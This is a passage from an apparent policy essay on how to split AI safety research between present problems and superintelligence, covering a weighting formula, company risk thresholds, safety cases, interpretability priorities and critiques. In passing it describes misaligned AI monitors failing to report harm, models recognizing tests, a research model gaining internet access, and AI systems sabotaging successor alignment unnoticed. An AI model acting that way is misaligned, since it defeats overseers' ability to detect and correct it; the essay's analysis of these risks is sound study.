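The weight *w* is the probability of superintelligence, times how much is at stake compared with present problems, times the chance that work done now will still apply. If the probability is 0.1, the stakes are 20 times as high, and the chance that current work applies is 0.1, then *w* is 0.2 and superintelligence gets 0.2/1.2, or 17%, of the effort. Raising that last chance to 0.5 makes *w* 1 and the share 50%.

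| Probability | Relative stakes | Chance that work still applies | Weight | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 99.5% |

Two funders can agree on how likely superintelligence is and still want very different budgets for alignment research on current systems, because they disagree about whether that research will apply to superintelligence. Better evidence on that question could change their budgets as much as better evidence about whether superintelligence is feasible.

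The last row shows where the model becomes hard to believe. Someone who counts all future generations among the stakes could easily arrive at 20,000 or much more, which would leave almost nothing for present problems. Lowering the probability doesn't solve this. With the same stakes, a probability of one in a thousand gives a share of 67%, and one in a million gives 0.2%. Nobody has evidence that could tell those two probabilities apart, so the calculation would only make a guess look precise. A funder might reasonably cap the share whatever the formula gives.

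The model also leaves out work that helps with both problems. Suppose a funder has twelve researchers and, using the weights in the first row, assigns ten to present problems and two to superintelligence. All twelve could instead study how models behave when they recognize a test. If that work is 80% as useful for present problems as specialized research, and 60% as useful for superintelligence, it is worth as much as 9.6 specialists on present problems and 7.2 on superintelligence. That is slightly less for present problems than the original split provides, and more than three times as much for superintelligence.

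This is the best argument for a shared agenda, but it depends on the two percentages. Researchers who want funding have a reason to exaggerate them, and they can claim some relevance to superintelligence for almost any project.

The formula has two smaller limitations. First, it assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first bit of effort on any problem extremely valuable, so every problem gets some share. But half a researcher may achieve nothing on a theory that needs ten people for a decade. Second, the shares apply to a whole field. If other funders already spend more than 17% on superintelligence, someone who accepts the first row should spend the next dollar on present problems.

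### Indicators and thresholds

Stating assumptions is of little use unless somebody checks them. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, and the obstacles that might slow them down. They call this a fairly modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts and perhaps help people steer AI progress.

One possible indicator is the ratio λ/β from the economic model of self-improvement, which must be above 1 for software progress to accelerate without more chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true ratio could easily be 1 or slightly more. In four other areas of software, the median estimates were above 1 but also too uncertain to show whether the true ratios are. All these estimates are based on human research, so they are only a rough guide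 to what would happen if AI did the research.

An indicator is more useful if a company has decided in advance what to do when the indicator reaches a certain level. OpenAI has such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After getting this evidence and after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

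The threshold may have made a difference, but it is hard to say how much. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. The evidence would be clearer if a company stopped because of a test result alone, without an embarrassing public incident.

Anthropic has a threshold closer to superintelligence. It concerns how much AI accelerates the company's own progress, whether that acceleration is observed or only expected. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

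Acting on an expectation is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma, since a company that waited for proof might have no time left to prepare. But outsiders can't check what a company expects, so a less scrupulous company could adopt whatever expectation suited it. Outsiders do have METR's estimate of the acceleration, published five days earlier. The threshold also needs consequences that the company can't easily weaken after meeting it.

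### Safety cases

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now uses safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes four kinds of safety case:

| Kind | Claim | Main weakness |
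|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | It stops being true as ability grows |
| Supervision | People would notice harmful behavior and stop it in time | AI monitors might be misaligned too, and fail to report it |
| Incentives | Training led the system to pursue the intended goal | Training can't cover every situation |
| Understanding | Analysis of the system shows that it will only act safely | Nobody can yet do such an analysis |

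Inability to cause serious harm is a reasonable argument for the safety of many current models, and METR relied mainly on it in its review of Anthropic's risk report, but it can't apply to a superintelligence. To stay open to superintelligence, a company that depends on this argument today should already be working on the one it will need next, and should know at which test result it will have to switch.

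Supervision is the most likely replacement, and OpenAI has strengthened it. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such a system would have been very useful at Hugging Face, where the agents worked for hours. But it might be too slow to stop a much faster AI, and it doesn't help if nobody realizes they should give the order.

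### Anthropic's turn in interpretability

An understanding safety case would depend on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team began shifting its focus from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can be useful within 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

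Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already made a similar choice. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move towards safety problems where it can test its methods on today's models. His stated influences include Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested.

In some ways this keeps the research open to superintelligence. Tools that read a model's internal activity could help detect whether it distinguishes tests from real use, which researchers can't rule out by watching behavior alone. When a tool in daily use fails, people can also see the failure and learn from it. And 18 months is a fairly long time for someone who expects AI to accelerate AI research. If the most dangerous systems are only a few years away, a method that takes ten years to develop will come too late.

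But the change also narrows what the team is likely to discover. A translation into text has to use human concepts, and a superintelligence might have concepts that people lack. The translation could then be fluent but leave out the most important part. A full account of the mechanisms would be less likely to have this gap, which is why the older goal mattered for a safety case based on understanding. Researchers may also find it hard to return to that goal, because a project that needs five years and has nothing to show for the first three would not satisfy an 18-month rule.

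The choice seems reasonable for a single team, especially after years of difficulty with the alternative, but it would be a mistake for the whole field to make it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on methods developers can use now but also recommends investing in slower work, including agent foundations (the kind of theory MIRI pursued), formal methods and the science of deep learning. Theory of this kind is a hedge against a change in how developers build AI. Universities could do much of it without access to the largest models, but they would need the companies' help to explain those models fully.

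### Empty gestures and borrowed credibility

People who think superintelligence needs research of its own may find all this rather weak. Writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna called for more work on current systems "while keeping scalability to more advanced future systems in mind". A laboratory could do that for years without changing any of its experiments.

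Google DeepMind's plan is open to this complaint. Google DeepMind expects that AI systems may have taken over much of the research before superintelligence arrives, and that each aligned generation will help align the next. The paper calls this bootstrapping. Bootstrapping works only if the earlier systems are aligned. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best work on its successor, and people might not notice if it sabotaged the research. Leaving superintelligence for later therefore depends heavily on alignment succeeding now.

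One way to test whether openness to superintelligence is empty is to ask what evidence would change the researchers' plans and whether anybody is collecting it. The paper identifies such evidence for some of the risks it defers. For example, a system's goals might drift if it could form new concepts while working, so the paper recommends tracking how well AI learns new skills on the spot. It identifies nothing similar to track for superintelligence as a whole, because nobody knows which other new abilities to expect, so the complaint that its openness is empty seems fair in that case.

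Critics on the other side think even a little openness does harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive while existing models urgently need governing. When respected researchers plan for superintelligence, the idea can start to seem more certain than the evidence supports. That impression may also suit companies that want investors to believe their products will lead to something immensely powerful.

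Researchers can reduce this risk by stating how likely they think superintelligence is and what evidence would lower their estimate. Being open also means being willing to study superintelligence less, so they should give it less attention if forecasts of AI ability repeatedly turn out too high or a method keeps failing to transfer.

The two sides can sometimes cooperate without settling their disagreement. *Bridging the gap* proposes that they borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Someone who worries about hospital software and someone who worries about superintelligence could both want companies to report serious AI failures. Such agreements last only while the reasons lead to the same decision. The same two people might disagree about banning the open release of powerful models, which one might see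 as a necessary precaution and the other as an advantage for the largest companies.
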